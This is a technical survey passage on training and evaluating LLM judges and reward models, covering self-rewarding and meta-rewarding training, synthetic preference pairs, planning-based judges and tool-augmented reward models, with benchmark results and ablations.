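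$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(t \mid c)\big] = \sum_t \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(t \mid c) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities of all possible traces always add up to one. Imitating its own unfiltered output gives the judge no direction in which to change. Now let $R(t)$ be 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and keep only the right traces:

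$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(t \mid c)\big] = \nabla_\theta \Pr(\text{right verdict} \mid c)$$

The average update now raises the chance of a right verdict. In self-training, therefore, everything the judge learns comes from the filter. The formula may also explain why STaR-SFT can gain little in practice. It gives the average over infinitely many samples, but a real update uses only a few. Much of each update therefore pushes the judge toward particular wordings, and these pushes would cancel out only over many samples.

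When the traces come from a teacher, the first average is no longer zero, because imitation moves the student toward the teacher wherever the two differ. A base model differs from DeepSeek-V3 in almost everything that judging requires, so it has to learn to follow the format, choose criteria and compare the answers point by point. It can learn all of this even from a trace that ends with the wrong verdict.

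Filtering also changes which cases remain. If DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the labels 80% of the time, a filter would remove about 1,800 of the 9,000 traces that Zhang and colleagues used for imitation, mostly from hard or ambiguous cases. On questions of taste, some of the discarded verdicts would be reasonable ones that the annotator disagreed with.

The student judge does learn some wrong verdicts by imitating unfiltered traces, but Zhang and colleagues then trained it with GRPO on 21,000 further cases, rewarding it for matching the label. Its average over five benchmarks rose from 75.1% to 79.4%. This kind of online training can correct wrong verdicts as long as the judge has learned to reason about the case at all. They do not say whether unfiltered traces had their advantage before this stage, after it or both.

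Distillation does not always work this well, and the judge trained to imitate GPT-4 lost five points. That judge began as an instruction-tuned model that could already reason about answers, so GPT-4's traces replaced ways of reasoning that worked, whereas Qwen3-8B-Base had few of these to lose. A direct test would train the same student on the same teacher traces in three separate runs: imitating all the traces, imitating only the filtered traces, and using the traces as DPO pairs. Zhang and colleagues compared only the first two, so their result does not show whether the wrong traces would have been more useful as the rejected judgments in DPO pairs.

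## 2024 to early 2025: offline training without human preference labels

Con-J learned from about 220,000 human-labelled comparisons. Labels on that scale are expensive, and comparing answers in mathematics or code often takes an expert. The labels also go out of date because they describe the answers of older, weaker models. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) adds that a reward model trained on human preferences may be limited by human ability, and that a frozen reward model cannot improve alongside the policy.

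In 2024, researchers at Meta tried two ways to train without human preference labels. In one, a model grades its own judgments. In the other, developers create pairs of answers, deliberately making one worse, so they already know which is better. Yang and colleagues write in their survey that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence, and both methods have this weakness. A model that learns from its own judgments may strengthen its biases, and a model that learns from artificial flaws may only learn to recognise how the developers made them.

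### A model that judges its own judgments

Yuan and colleagues had a model answer prompts and score its own answers, then trained it with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) argued that this objective trains the model to answer but not to judge, so progress soon stalls. Wu and colleagues therefore had Llama 3 8B Instruct answer prompts as an actor, score the answers as a judge, and compare its own judgments as a meta-judge.

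Each round uses 5,000 prompts. The actor writes seven answers to each prompt, and the judge scores every answer eleven times on a five-point scale, with a short justification. This produces up to 385,000 judgments per round. Each answer's final score is the average of its eleven scores.

Judges tend to prefer long answers, so training on the highest and lowest scores makes answers longer every round. To counter this, Wu and colleagues treat answers with similar scores as equally good. If $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores for a prompt, the preferred answer is the shortest one that scores at least

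$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\, S_{\min}$$

and the rejected answer is the longest one in a matching band at the bottom. With scores between 3.8 and 4.8 and $\rho = 0.4$, any answer above 4.4 can win and any answer below 4.2 can lose.

To train the judge, the method takes the answer to each prompt whose eleven scores vary most, since the judge is least certain about it. The meta-judge compares the judgments of that answer two at a time and decides which one applies the scoring rubric more accurately. Eleven judgments form 55 pairs, and the meta-judge sees each pair in both orders. If it tends to choose whichever judgment comes first, wins in first place count for less. For example, if 60% of all wins come from first place, each of those wins has a weight of 0.4 and each win from second place has a weight of 0.6. The method then gives each judgment $m$ a rating $\varepsilon_m$ by maximising

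$$\sum_{m,n} B_{mn} \log \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)$$

where $B_{mn}$ is the weighted count of wins of $m$ over $n$. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, applied to judgments instead of answers. The judgments with the highest and lowest ratings form a DPO pair, unless the preferred one is too long. Unlike in STaR-DPO, the model's own opinion decides which trace wins, not a label.

Over four rounds, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, and its score on Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, rose from 20.6% to 29.1%. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and a correction removes the advantage of longer answers.

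Judge training explains only part of this gain. Before the first round, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the model to judge using human rankings from the Open Assistant dataset, so the method starts from human preferences, although it collects no more afterwards. This fine-tuning alone raised the AlpacaEval win rate to 25.5%. A control run with length control but no judge training reached 35.5%, so training the judge added about 4 of the 16.5 points. On Arena-Hard, the control run ended at 27.3%, and its difference from the full method could be noise because each score has a margin of about two points.

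Wu and colleagues also saw only a slight improvement in mathematics. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes existing self-rewarding methods as performing poorly there.

The evidence that the model became a better judge is weaker. Before training, it agreed with held-out human rankings 62.8% of the time. Agreement fell to 57.7% after one round, rose to 66.6% after the second, and was back at 63.0% after the fourth. Wu and colleagues attribute the late decline to a growing difference between the model's answers and the human-written answers in the test. But judge training also showed little benefit on answers from the original model. GPT-4's agreement with the model's choice of best and worst answers rose from 55.8% to 64.5%, while the control run reached 64.4% without judge training.

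Biases in the meta-judge and the judge may explain why judging didn't improve further. When two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. Its preference for the judgment in first place rose from 44% to 68%, despite the weighting meant to offset position bias. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones.

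These changes probably reinforced one another. If the meta-judge slightly prefers generous judgments, more of them win in the DPO pairs, and training on those pairs makes the judge more generous. The meta-judge has the same weights, so it also changes, and nothing outside the model corrects it. Wu and colleagues stopped training the judge after the second round and trained only the actor in the last two. They report that position bias hindered further improvement in the third round.

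### Manufacturing a worse answer

In *Self-Taught Evaluators* (August 2024), Wang, Kulikov and colleagues described a way to get labels that don't depend on the judge's opinion. They started with WildChat, a collection of real user conversations with a chatbot, and used Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, to sort the instructions by topic. They kept 20,582 instructions that it classified as reasoning.

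For each instruction, Mixtral writes an ordinary answer. It then writes a closely related instruction with a different meaning, and a good answer to that one. The second answer serves as the worse answer to the original instruction. In the ocean example, the model might change the request to two animal species that live in rivers and answer "Otter and trout," which answers the modified request well but not the original.

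A judge trained on answers to altered instructions scored 83.8% on RewardBench, compared with 80.7% for one trained on deliberately bad answers. A likely reason is that deliberately bad answers have visible faults, which a judge can spot without reading the instruction closely, whereas an answer to a slightly altered instruction is as fluent and careful as the correct one.

The training itself is rejection sampling fine-tuning in rounds:

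1. Sample 15 judgments of each pair, with the two answers in random order.
2. Discard judgments that choose the wrong answer, and discard the pair if none are left.
3. Keep one correct judgment per pair at random, and balance the set so that each position wins equally often.
4. Fine-tune the original Llama 3 70B Instruct on the result, and use the new judge to sample the next round.

Each round starts again from the original model, so only the traces carry over and any damage to the weights does not accumulate. The training set can also grow, because a better judge reaches the correct verdict on more of the difficult pairs.

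The table gives RewardBench accuracy in percent. HelpSteer2, which Wang, Kulikov and colleagues used for comparison, is a dataset of about 10,000 human annotations.

| Judge | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama 3 70B | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Synthetic pairs, round 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Synthetic pairs, round 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
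| HelpSteer2, round 1 | 85.6 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| HelpSteer2, round 4 | 87.0 | 94.1 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 |

In the main comparison, the judge trained on synthetic pairs without human labels scored 88.3% after five rounds of training, while the judge trained on human labels scored 85.6% after one. The human-label judge did better when both had one round, and the synthetic judge led by only 1.3 points after several rounds each. The synthetic judge was also worse at reasoning, even though all its training instructions came from the reasoning category. Its reasoning score peaked at 83.9% in the third round and then fell. A scalar model trained on HelpSteer2 from the same base scored 88.8%, higher than both generative judges.

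Accuracy on ordinary chat fell by one point from the untrained model's 97.6%. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues suggest that this happened because the training data concentrated on harder cases. The judge trained on HelpSteer2 lost more accuracy, so the drop does not seem specific to synthetic pairs.

Imitation worked surprisingly well in Self-Taught Evaluators, given that STaR-SFT gained nothing on UltraFeedback. Two differences may explain this, though neither explanation has been cleanly tested. First, Self-Taught Evaluators keeps only one trace per pair, so easy cases do not outweigh hard ones. Second, Mixtral wrote the first round's judgments. When Llama judged the same Mixtral answers instead, the first-round score was 80.0% rather than 83.9%, so part of the early gain came from another model.

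### Separating the plan from its execution

The same group at Meta then combined manufactured pairs with DPO. In January 2025, *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EvalPlanner, a judge that writes a plan for the evaluation before carrying it out. Earlier methods often prescribed what a trace should contain, such as a list of criteria. Saha and colleagues let the model decide, since checking an essay and checking a proof require different steps.

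In one of the paper's examples, a user supplies a sentence about a French pub called The Phoenix and asks for two attributes, the name and the type of establishment. One answer also gives the location and price range, while the other gives only what the user requested. The judge plans to check for the requested attributes, check their values, and look for anything extra. It then follows the plan and chooses the shorter answer. The example also shows a weakness of planning. The plan includes a reference answer that lists the type as "French pub", so the judge faults both answers for writing only "pub". This questionable standard did not change the verdict because both answers failed it.

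If $x$ is the instruction, $a$ and $b$ are the two answers, $z$ is the plan, $e$ its execution and $v$ the verdict, the intended process is

$$p(v \mid x,a,b) = \sum_{z}\sum_{e} p(v \mid e,z,x,a,b)\; p(e \mid z,x,a,b)\; p(z \mid x)$$

The last factor contains only the instruction. The model writes the initial training plans without the answers, so it cannot tailor a plan to favour one of them. The finished judge, however, receives both answers from the start, and nothing prevents its plans from favouring one.

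The data consist of 17,588 WildChat pairs from *Self-Taught Evaluators* and 4,141 new pairs from MATH, a set of competition problems. Mixtral attempts each MATH problem several times, and each pair contains one solution with the correct final answer and one with a wrong answer. J1, a later judge trained by online reinforcement learning, reuses synthetic pairs of this kind.

For each case, the model samples five plans and executes each plan eight times, four times with the answers in each order, which gives 40 traces. Saha and colleagues first fine-tune the model on one correct trace per case for 5,000 cases, then apply DPO to correct and incorrect traces from those cases. A second round of DPO uses the remaining 17,000 or so cases, with new traces from the updated judge.

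They describe this as optimising both plans and executions, but the way they define the pairs casts doubt on the first part. Both traces in a pair share a plan and differ in the execution. Writing $+$ for the correct trace and $-$ for the incorrect one,

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(z,e^+,v^+ \mid x,a,b)}{\pi_\theta(z,e^-,v^- \mid x,a,b)} = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(e^+,v^+ \mid z,x,a,b)}{\pi_\theta(e^-,v^- \mid z,x,a,b)}$$

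because the probability of the plan appears in both traces and cancels. The same happens for the reference model. The standard DPO loss therefore teaches the judge to execute a given plan well, but gives no direct signal about which plan to write. Suppose one plan leads to four correct verdicts and another to four wrong ones. That would be good evidence about the plans, yet neither plan yields a pair. The judge can still learn about planning from the imitation stage, and its plans may change indirectly because all parts of the trace use the same weights.

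EvalPlanner scored 93.9% on RewardBench, up from 84.0% for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the model it was trained from. The Salesforce judge of the same size scored 92.7% with 680,000 training examples. After one round of DPO on 5,000 cases, EvalPlanner already scored 92.3%. Using all 22,000 cases in a single round gave 92.5%, so the extra data helped little until a second round added fresh traces. Lanchantin and colleagues saw a similar benefit from refreshes when they trained policies.

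The ablations use a smaller judge-training set of 2,500 MATH cases. Training on verdicts without traces raised RewardBench accuracy from 84.0% to 86.2%. Imitating correct traces gave 86.8%, and DPO after imitation gave 90.5%. As in the 2024 papers with labelled data, contrasting correct and incorrect traces contributed more than imitation. Letting the model choose its own form of plan gave 86.8%, compared with 84.8% when the plan had to be a list of verification questions and 83.9% when it had to be a list of criteria. Sampling more traces per case raised accuracy from 88.8%, with three plans and four executions of each, to 90.5%, with five plans and eight executions of each.

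### Whether the judges learned the construction

A manufactured label is independent of the judge, which avoids the drift that Wu and colleagues observed, but its quality depends on how it was made. In a training example published by Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, the user asks for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". One answer gives the percentage difference as about 35%, and the other gives the percentage increase from 12,000 to 16,200 as about 35%. The answers are otherwise almost identical. The judge gives both full marks for accuracy, relevance, clarity and use of the formula, then prefers the first because it uses the term "percentage difference".

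That verdict counts as correct, although the second answer is at least as good. The alteration changed the instruction's wording but hardly its meaning, so the example rewards an answer for echoing the user's words. Nobody measured how many of the pairs have this problem.

The synthetic judge's largest gain on RewardBench was in Chat Hard, from 58.9% to 84.2%. According to *RewardBench* (2024), 319 of the 456 comparisons in that category come from the adversarial part of LLMBar, a test of whether judges notice that an answer ignores the instruction. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built 226 of these by answering a closely related instruction and using the result as the worse answer. About half of Chat Hard was therefore built in nearly the same way as the training data. Zeng and colleagues checked their pairs by hand,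 so a high score still reflects a useful skill, but it is weaker evidence of how the judge handles other kinds of mistake.

This overlap may add a few points, but other results show that it cannot account for most of the gain. The HelpSteer2 judge was trained without altered instructions, yet it reached 77.2% on Chat Hard after four rounds, compared with 80.3% for the synthetic judge at the same stage. Saha and colleagues trained one version of EvalPlanner only on mathematical pairs, and its accuracy rose from 70.2% to 79.8%. A version trained only on WildChat pairs reached 82.9%. When Wang, Kulikov and colleagues applied their method to coding instructions, accuracy on Chat Hard fell from 58.9% to 55.9%.

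The Self-Taught Evaluator improved less on tests with human labels than on RewardBench, where it gained 13 points. Its agreement with people on MT-Bench rose only from 77.8% to 78.9% over five rounds, and its accuracy on HelpSteer2's validation set rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. The judge learned something about human preferences from pairs that no person labelled, but much less than the RewardBench gain suggests.

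It was also still biased by the order of the answers, despite the balanced training set. On RewardBench, it scored 91.1% when the better answer always came second and 85.5% when the better answer always came first.

Saha and colleagues tested a later version of the Self-Taught Evaluator, which scores 90.0% on RewardBench, alongside their own judges. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each judge got right with the answers in both orders. A judge that guessed independently each time would score 25%. Saha and colleagues built FollowBenchEval, a set of 205 comparisons in which only one answer satisfies every constraint in the instruction.

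| Judge | RM-Bench | FollowBenchEval | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama 3.1 70B | 64.9 | 44.4 | 50.3 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator | 73.6 | 46.8 | 48.3 |
| EvalPlanner from Llama 3.1 70B | 80.0 | 56.6 | 50.9 |
| Untrained Llama 3.3 70B | 69.5 | 52.2 | 48.6 |
| EvalPlanner from Llama 3.3 70B | 82.1 | 65.4 | 56.6 |

The best evidence that these judges learned more than surface features comes from RM-Bench, which tests whether style distracts a judge from small errors. EvalPlanner training raised Llama 3.1's score by 15 points and Llama 3.3's by nearly 13. The Llama 3.3 version scored 84.3% on the benchmark's hard subset, where the other judges did worse than on the easy subset.

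Results were mixed on the difficult questions in JudgeBench. The Self-Taught Evaluator did no better than an untrained model, and the version of EvalPlanner trained from Llama 3.1 improved on that model by less than a point. The version trained from Llama 3.3 gained eight points overall but lost two on code. Training on manufactured pairs can teach a judge to compare answers carefully, but it may not help when the judge cannot solve the problem itself. The two versions of EvalPlanner scored within 0.1 points of each other on RewardBench, so that benchmark did not reveal the gap between them on harder questions.

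## 2023 to mid-2025: reward models that consult tools and outside sources

Training on better comparisons can make a judge more careful, but some checks are hard for any judge without tools, because it has only its weights and the text it is given. To check a sum, it has to recall or imitate the arithmetic, and to check a program, it has to predict what each line would do. It also tends to count badly, because it reads tokens rather than words or letters. Its weights contain nothing about events later than its training data, and little about subjects that the data rarely mention.

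*Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from school arithmetic. Karlee has 100 grapes and three-fifths as many strawberries, and she gives each of two friends a fifth of each fruit. One answer correctly works out that she keeps 60 grapes, and that she started with 60 strawberries and gave away 24. It then calculates 60 − 24 as 34 instead of 36, so it gives a total of 94 fruits left instead of 96. A judge could easily miss the slip because the method is right and the writing is as fluent as in a correct answer, but a calculator finds it at once. Li and colleagues point out that people who label comparisons also use calculators and search engines for difficult cases.

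Tools can improve a judge in three ways. A search can supply information missing from the judge's weights, and a program can compute an exact result. Using a tool can also make the judge check a claim it would otherwise have skipped, which may help even if the tool returns nothing new. The distinction matters because a developer can require such checks without running searches or code. Papers usually report the combined effect, but a few experiments come close to separating the causes.

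### Themis: tool use learned by imitation

Li and colleagues published their judge, Themis, in October 2023. They built it from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and it scores one answer at a time in five steps:

1. It writes a thought about whether the answer needs checking with a tool.
2. It writes the tool call, including the input.
3. The tool's result, called the observation, enters the trace.
4. It writes a rationale that draws the evidence together.
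5. A linear layer turns all of this into a single number.

The first three steps can repeat if the judge needs several tools. For the answer about Karlee's fruit, Themis sends six equations to a calculator. The observation shows that 60 − (2 × 12) does not equal 34, and Themis concludes in its rationale that the final total is also wrong. Themis is a hybrid that reasons in text like a generative judge but then outputs a scalar score.

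The training loss has a part for each role:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} + \alpha\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{tool}(t)} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{observation}(t)}\big) + \omega\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}\right)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the final scores of the better and the worse answer. The other terms are imitation losses on the thoughts and tool calls, on the observations, and on the rationale. $T$ is the number of tool calls. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and each of $\beta$ and $\omega$ to either 0 or 1. Setting $\alpha = 0$ leaves an ordinary scalar reward model.

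Themis learned to use tools entirely by imitating traces that GPT-4 had helped write. It made no tool calls of its own during training, so it could not learn which calls led to better scores. TIR-Judge, a later judge, learned tool use by reinforcement learning instead.

The dataset contains about 15,000 cases, 13,604 of them for training. It covers seven tools: a calculator, a code interpreter, a translator, a calendar, a weather service, Google search and Wikipedia search. Some cases need the calendar and the weather service in sequence. Most of the questions and correct answers come from existing datasets. When a dataset had no wrong answer, a model usually wrote a plausible one. GPT-4 then wrote the thought and the tool call, people ran the tool and recorded the result, and GPT-4 wrote the rationale. Li and colleagues discarded traces with invalid formats, failed calls or more than three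 rounds of interaction.

The table compares Themis with a scalar model built from the same Vicuna-7B and trained on the same answers. It shows each model's accuracy, in percent, after training on the cases for all the tools together.

| Test cases | Scalar model | Themis |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 84.0 | 100.0 |
| Weather | 83.5 | 100.0 |
| Calendar and weather | 81.3 | 99.3 |
| Code | 88.4 | 99.5 |
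| Calculator | 94.2 | 98.1 |
| Translation | 33.7 | 90.9 |
| Wikipedia search | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| Google search | 72.4 | 64.9 |
| All cases | 75.6 | 93.3 |

The overall gain of 17.7 points is less impressive than it looks. Translation makes up a fifth of the test but, going by the number of cases for each tool, accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gain. The scalar model scored far below 50% on translation, so it had probably learned to prefer the wrong answers. For weather questions, Li and colleagues took the correct answers from the weather tool when they built the dataset, so a judge that calls the same tool can look up the label. The code cases came with tests that the correct programs pass and the wrong ones fail, and Themis could run those tests.

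The calculator cases left little room for improvement. A scalar model trained on them alone scored 98.1% without a calculator, while Themis scored 98.7% with one. A model of this size probably did not check every sum correctly in one pass, so the wrong answers may have had other signs that they were wrong.

Removing the rationale term from the loss lowered Themis's overall accuracy from 93.3% to 89.3%, and removing the observation term lowered it to 90.9%. Accuracy fell most in the cases that combine the calendar and the weather service, from 99.3% to 68.7% without the rationale term and 73.5% without the observation term. These results suggest that learning to write out the evidence helps Themis when it has to connect several steps. They don't measure the value of the tools, because Themis could still call them in both ablations.

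Themis also outperformed the scalar model on tests that Li and colleagues did not build around its tools. TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with several possible answers. The answer Themis scored highest was correct 36.8% of the time, compared with 30.7% for the scalar model. Li and colleagues also compare Themis with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters and no search engine, which reached 29.5%, but the scalar model is the fairer comparison.

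In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested Themis on their own data, and it did no better than guessing, scoring between 48.0% and 49.5%. They acknowledge that a fault in their setup may be responsible. Themis is also designed to use unit tests for each coding problem, which ordinary preference data do not include.

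### Judges assembled from separate checks

By 2025, developers could build a tool-using judge by prompting existing models. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) built RewardAgent by combining ArmoRM, an existing scalar reward model, with two checks carried out mainly by GPT-4o mini. They did not train any part of it.

A router, which is another prompted model, first reads the user's instruction and decides which checks it needs. The factuality check has four steps:

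1. Find the main factual contradiction between the two answers.
2. Write a search query that would settle it.
3. Gather evidence, either from Google or from the model's own knowledge.
4. Score the accuracy of each answer against that evidence.

Checking only the differences between the two answers saves many searches. An error that both answers share doesn't affect which one is better, so the judge can skip it when ranking them. Skipping shared errors could matter if a developer wanted an absolute score for each answer.

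The instruction check handles requirements that a program can test, such as a word limit or a banned word. The model lists these requirements and writes a short Python function for each one that returns true if the answer meets it and false otherwise. If the code fails to run, the model receives the error message and tries again. The check's score is the share of requirements that the answer meets.

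RewardAgent adds the results to the preference score:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is ArmoRM's score, $A_x$ is the set of checks that the router chose for instruction $x$, and $a_i$ is the result of check $i$. Peng and colleagues set all the weights to 1. Suppose ArmoRM scores two answers 0.7 and 0.5, but the first meets one of three requirements and the second meets all of them. The totals are 1.03 and 1.5, so the second wins. With equal weights, how much each score affects the total depends on its scale. If ArmoRM's scores had been 7 and 5, the first would have won despite breaking two requirements.

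Peng and colleagues tested RewardAgent on the chat part of RM-Bench, the knowledge part of JudgeBench and a new set of 444 answer pairs called IFBench. In each pair, one answer satisfies every constraint in the instruction and the other breaks at least one. RewardAgent averaged 72.5% across the three, compared with 56.5% for ArmoRM alone and 45.9% for GPT-4o mini alone. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, scored 69.1%.

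In the ablations, Peng and colleagues replaced one or both checks with a single call to the same model, which scored the answer directly. They also tried choosing the right check for each benchmark by hand instead of letting the router choose. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Version of RewardAgent | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, using the model's own knowledge | 73.1 | 68.2 | 75.5 |
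| Direct score instead of factuality check | 54.0 | 52.9 | 73.6 |
| Direct score instead of instruction check | 74.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Direct scores instead of both | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| Complete, with checks chosen by hand | 76.7 | 70.1 | 77.5 |

Findeis and colleagues built a similar system without a scalar reward model. It also starts by selecting tools that might help, but bases the selection on the answers as well as the topic. If no tool seems useful, it returns the verdict of an ordinary judge. Otherwise, it runs the chosen tools on each answer and gives the results to a language model, which makes the final choice.

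Its fact-checking tool is more thorough than RewardAgent's. It splits an answer into individual claims, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, and checks it with up to three web searches by default. The other two tools, one for programs and one for mathematics, use OpenAI's code interpreter.

### What exact computation adds

*T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) provides the cleanest test of computation. It tested small Llama models on verifying calculations with three-digit numbers and varied how many numbers each calculation contained. The accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model fell sharply as the calculations grew longer, but most of that drop disappeared when the model could write and run code. The task needs no outside facts, so the benefit must come from running the code or from writing the calculation down as a program.

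A model with 3 billion parameters stayed accurate without code, which fits poorly with Kang and colleagues' theory that treats arithmetic as memorised facts. For a verifier that judges statements of the form $a + b = c$, with $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $M-1$, there are $M^2(2M-1)$ possible statements, or about two billion for $M = 1000$. They argue that the information a model must store grows in proportion to $M^3$ without a tool and falls to zero with one. But a model that has learned to add digit by digit does not need to store the whole table. The 3-billion-parameter model may have learned to do this, and if so, better models will need a calculator less often for simple sums. Larger models will still lack information about events after their training.

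Kang and colleagues use tools to filter candidate answers. A tool-based check gives each answer a 0 or a 1, and the method multiplies this by the reward model's score. An answer that fails the check therefore cannot outrank one that passes with a positive score. RewardAgent adds the scores instead, so a high preference score can make up for a failed check. Multiplication is safer when the check is reliable, but if the model writes a faulty check, a good answer can score zero.

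Generated code also helps with checking counting and format rules. Replacing RewardAgent's instruction check with a direct score lowered its IFBench accuracy from 75.5% to 60.4%. The check was most useful for small violations, since obvious ones can be found without a program. When the worse answer broke only one constraint, RewardAgent scored 78.0% and GPT-4o 54.4%. When it broke three or more, GPT-4o did better, at 85.1% to 78.7%, although that subset has only 47 cases.

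Findeis and colleagues tested judges on difficult code by pairing 310 correct solutions to competition problems with failed solutions by GPT-4. Ordinary judges chose the correct solution only 26% to 42% of the time. Adding tools raised the accuracy of a judge based on GPT-3.5 from 31% to 71%, and that of their strongest ordinary judge, based on GPT-4o, from 38% to 72%.

Part of this gain came from removing the judges' preference for GPT-4's programs over the existing solutions, which arose perhaps because models favour text that resembles their own. A judge that lost this preference but improved in no other way would reach about 50%. Running the code probably accounts for the remaining 20 points or so, by helping the judge tell working programs from broken ones.

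In mathematics, tools helped on one test but not on another. On 483 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of problems with correct and incorrect solutions, tools raised the strongest ordinary judge's score from 87.9% to 92.6%. On 116 school problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the same judge did better without tools than any version with them, all of which scored only about 56%. These problems may be difficult because of how they need to be set up, and a calculator can confirm that 60 − 24 is 36 but not that subtraction was the right step.

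Tools made judges up to nine points worse on simple programming problems. Judges based on GPT-4 models already scored above 97% on these problems, so they had little room to improve, and Findeis and colleagues suspect that running code introduced new errors.

### What new information adds

The evidence for search is weaker than for running code. Compared with the scalar model, Themis trained on all tools gained less than a point on the Wikipedia cases and lost 7.5 points on the Google cases. When trained on the Google cases alone, it gained 11 points, from 65.1% to 76.1%. Li and colleagues attribute the mixed result to the varied sources of the Google data, which overlap with other parts of the dataset. The test contains only 134 Google cases, so the 7.5-point loss is a difference of ten cases.

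The scalar model chose the correct weather report 83.5% of the time without looking anything up. Weather should be a better test, because a model cannot work out the humidity in Beijing on a particular day in June 2023, but the same cities and dates may have appeared in training, or the altered values may have looked implausible. Either way, the 16.5 points that Themis gained do not properly measure the value of the weather service.

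In the most direct comparison, Peng and colleagues changed only the source of evidence for RewardAgent's factuality check, from GPT-4o mini's own knowledge to Google. Search lowered the overall score from 72.5% to 70.3%, JudgeBench accuracy from 68.2% to 60.7%, and RM-Bench accuracy by about a point. In a version built on Llama 3 8B, search raised JudgeBench accuracy from 52.9% to 55.2% but lowered the overall score slightly.

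They suggest that the search results contained irrelevant material. The choice of questions may matter too. A search can easily settle when a building opened, but a short extract from a web page may not answer the difficult knowledge questions in JudgeBench. A comparison restricted to recent events would probably favour search, since the model's own knowledge would be missing or out of date, but neither benchmark was designed for that.

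Findeis and colleagues tested whether search helps a model judge long factual answers. GPT-4o mini wrote two answers to each of 100 questions, and the researchers put one to three errors into one of them, such as a wrong name, number or date. One altered answer, for example, gives the Leaning Tower of Pisa nine storeys instead of eight. Fact-checking raised the accuracy of a simple GPT-4o judge from 63% to 81%. Human annotators who expressed a preference chose the answer without the added errors about 77% of the time.

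A more detailed prompt achieved much of that gain without a search. With that prompt, a judge using the same GPT-4o scored 78% without tools and 80% with them. The errors concerned subjects that GPT-4o's training may already have covered, so a careful prompt could be enough to elicit the relevant facts.

Outside information is also useless if the judge ignores it. Developers can supply such information without a search by putting a reference answer in the prompt. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes this practice as widespread for question answering and studies how it fails because of the judge's own knowledge.

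Themis seemed to use what its tools returned. Li and colleagues took cases Themis had judged correctly and changed the observation, for example from "sunny" to "raining", so that the answer it had preferred became wrong. Accuracy against the new labels was only slightly lower, so the scores mostly followed the altered observation. But Themis did not follow every result. In one case, it called Google without a query and got a dictionary entry for "none". It described the result as unhelpful in its rationale and judged the answer on whether it addressed the question.

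### What a checking routine adds

RewardAgent's factuality ablation is the best evidence that the checking procedure itself improves accuracy. In the complete version, GPT-4o mini found a contradiction, asked a specific question about it, and answered from its own knowledge before scoring. The ablation replaced this check with a direct score from the same model. Neither version had access to a search engine, yet the check raised accuracy from 54.0% to 73.1% on RM-Bench and from 52.9% to 68.2% on JudgeBench.

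Some of the gain may come from extra computation or from pairwise judging, because the check takes several model calls instead of one and sees both answers together, while the direct scorer grades each answer separately. A difference of a few points may also be noise, since replacing both checks hurt performance on JudgeBench less than replacing the factuality check alone.

The improvement from 63% to 78% on long factual answers supports the same conclusion. The more detailed prompt comes from *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard. The prompt requires the judge to write its own answer first, compare both candidates with it, and correct any mistakes. Findeis and colleagues also extracted the verdict differently for the two prompts, but neither judge had tools. Writing an answer first probably makes the judge commit to specific facts before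 it reads a fluent but wrong version.

They also gave GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search without the routine's steps for choosing a tool and guiding its use, and asked it to judge as usual. This produced no notable gain on any of four datasets, including the competition programs, where the full system had improved accuracy by more than 30 points. The judge with the Arena-Hard prompt also often failed to give its verdict in the required format once it had tools.

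A fixed routine still works only if the system chooses the right check. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 errors that their system made after using tools on ordinary chat and safety questions. In nine, it had chosen an unsuitable tool. For example, when a harmful request called for a refusal, it sometimes checked the facts and preferred the more accurate answer. In 18 of the 30, the ordinary judge was also wrong, so using a tool had not fixed the judge's existing weakness.

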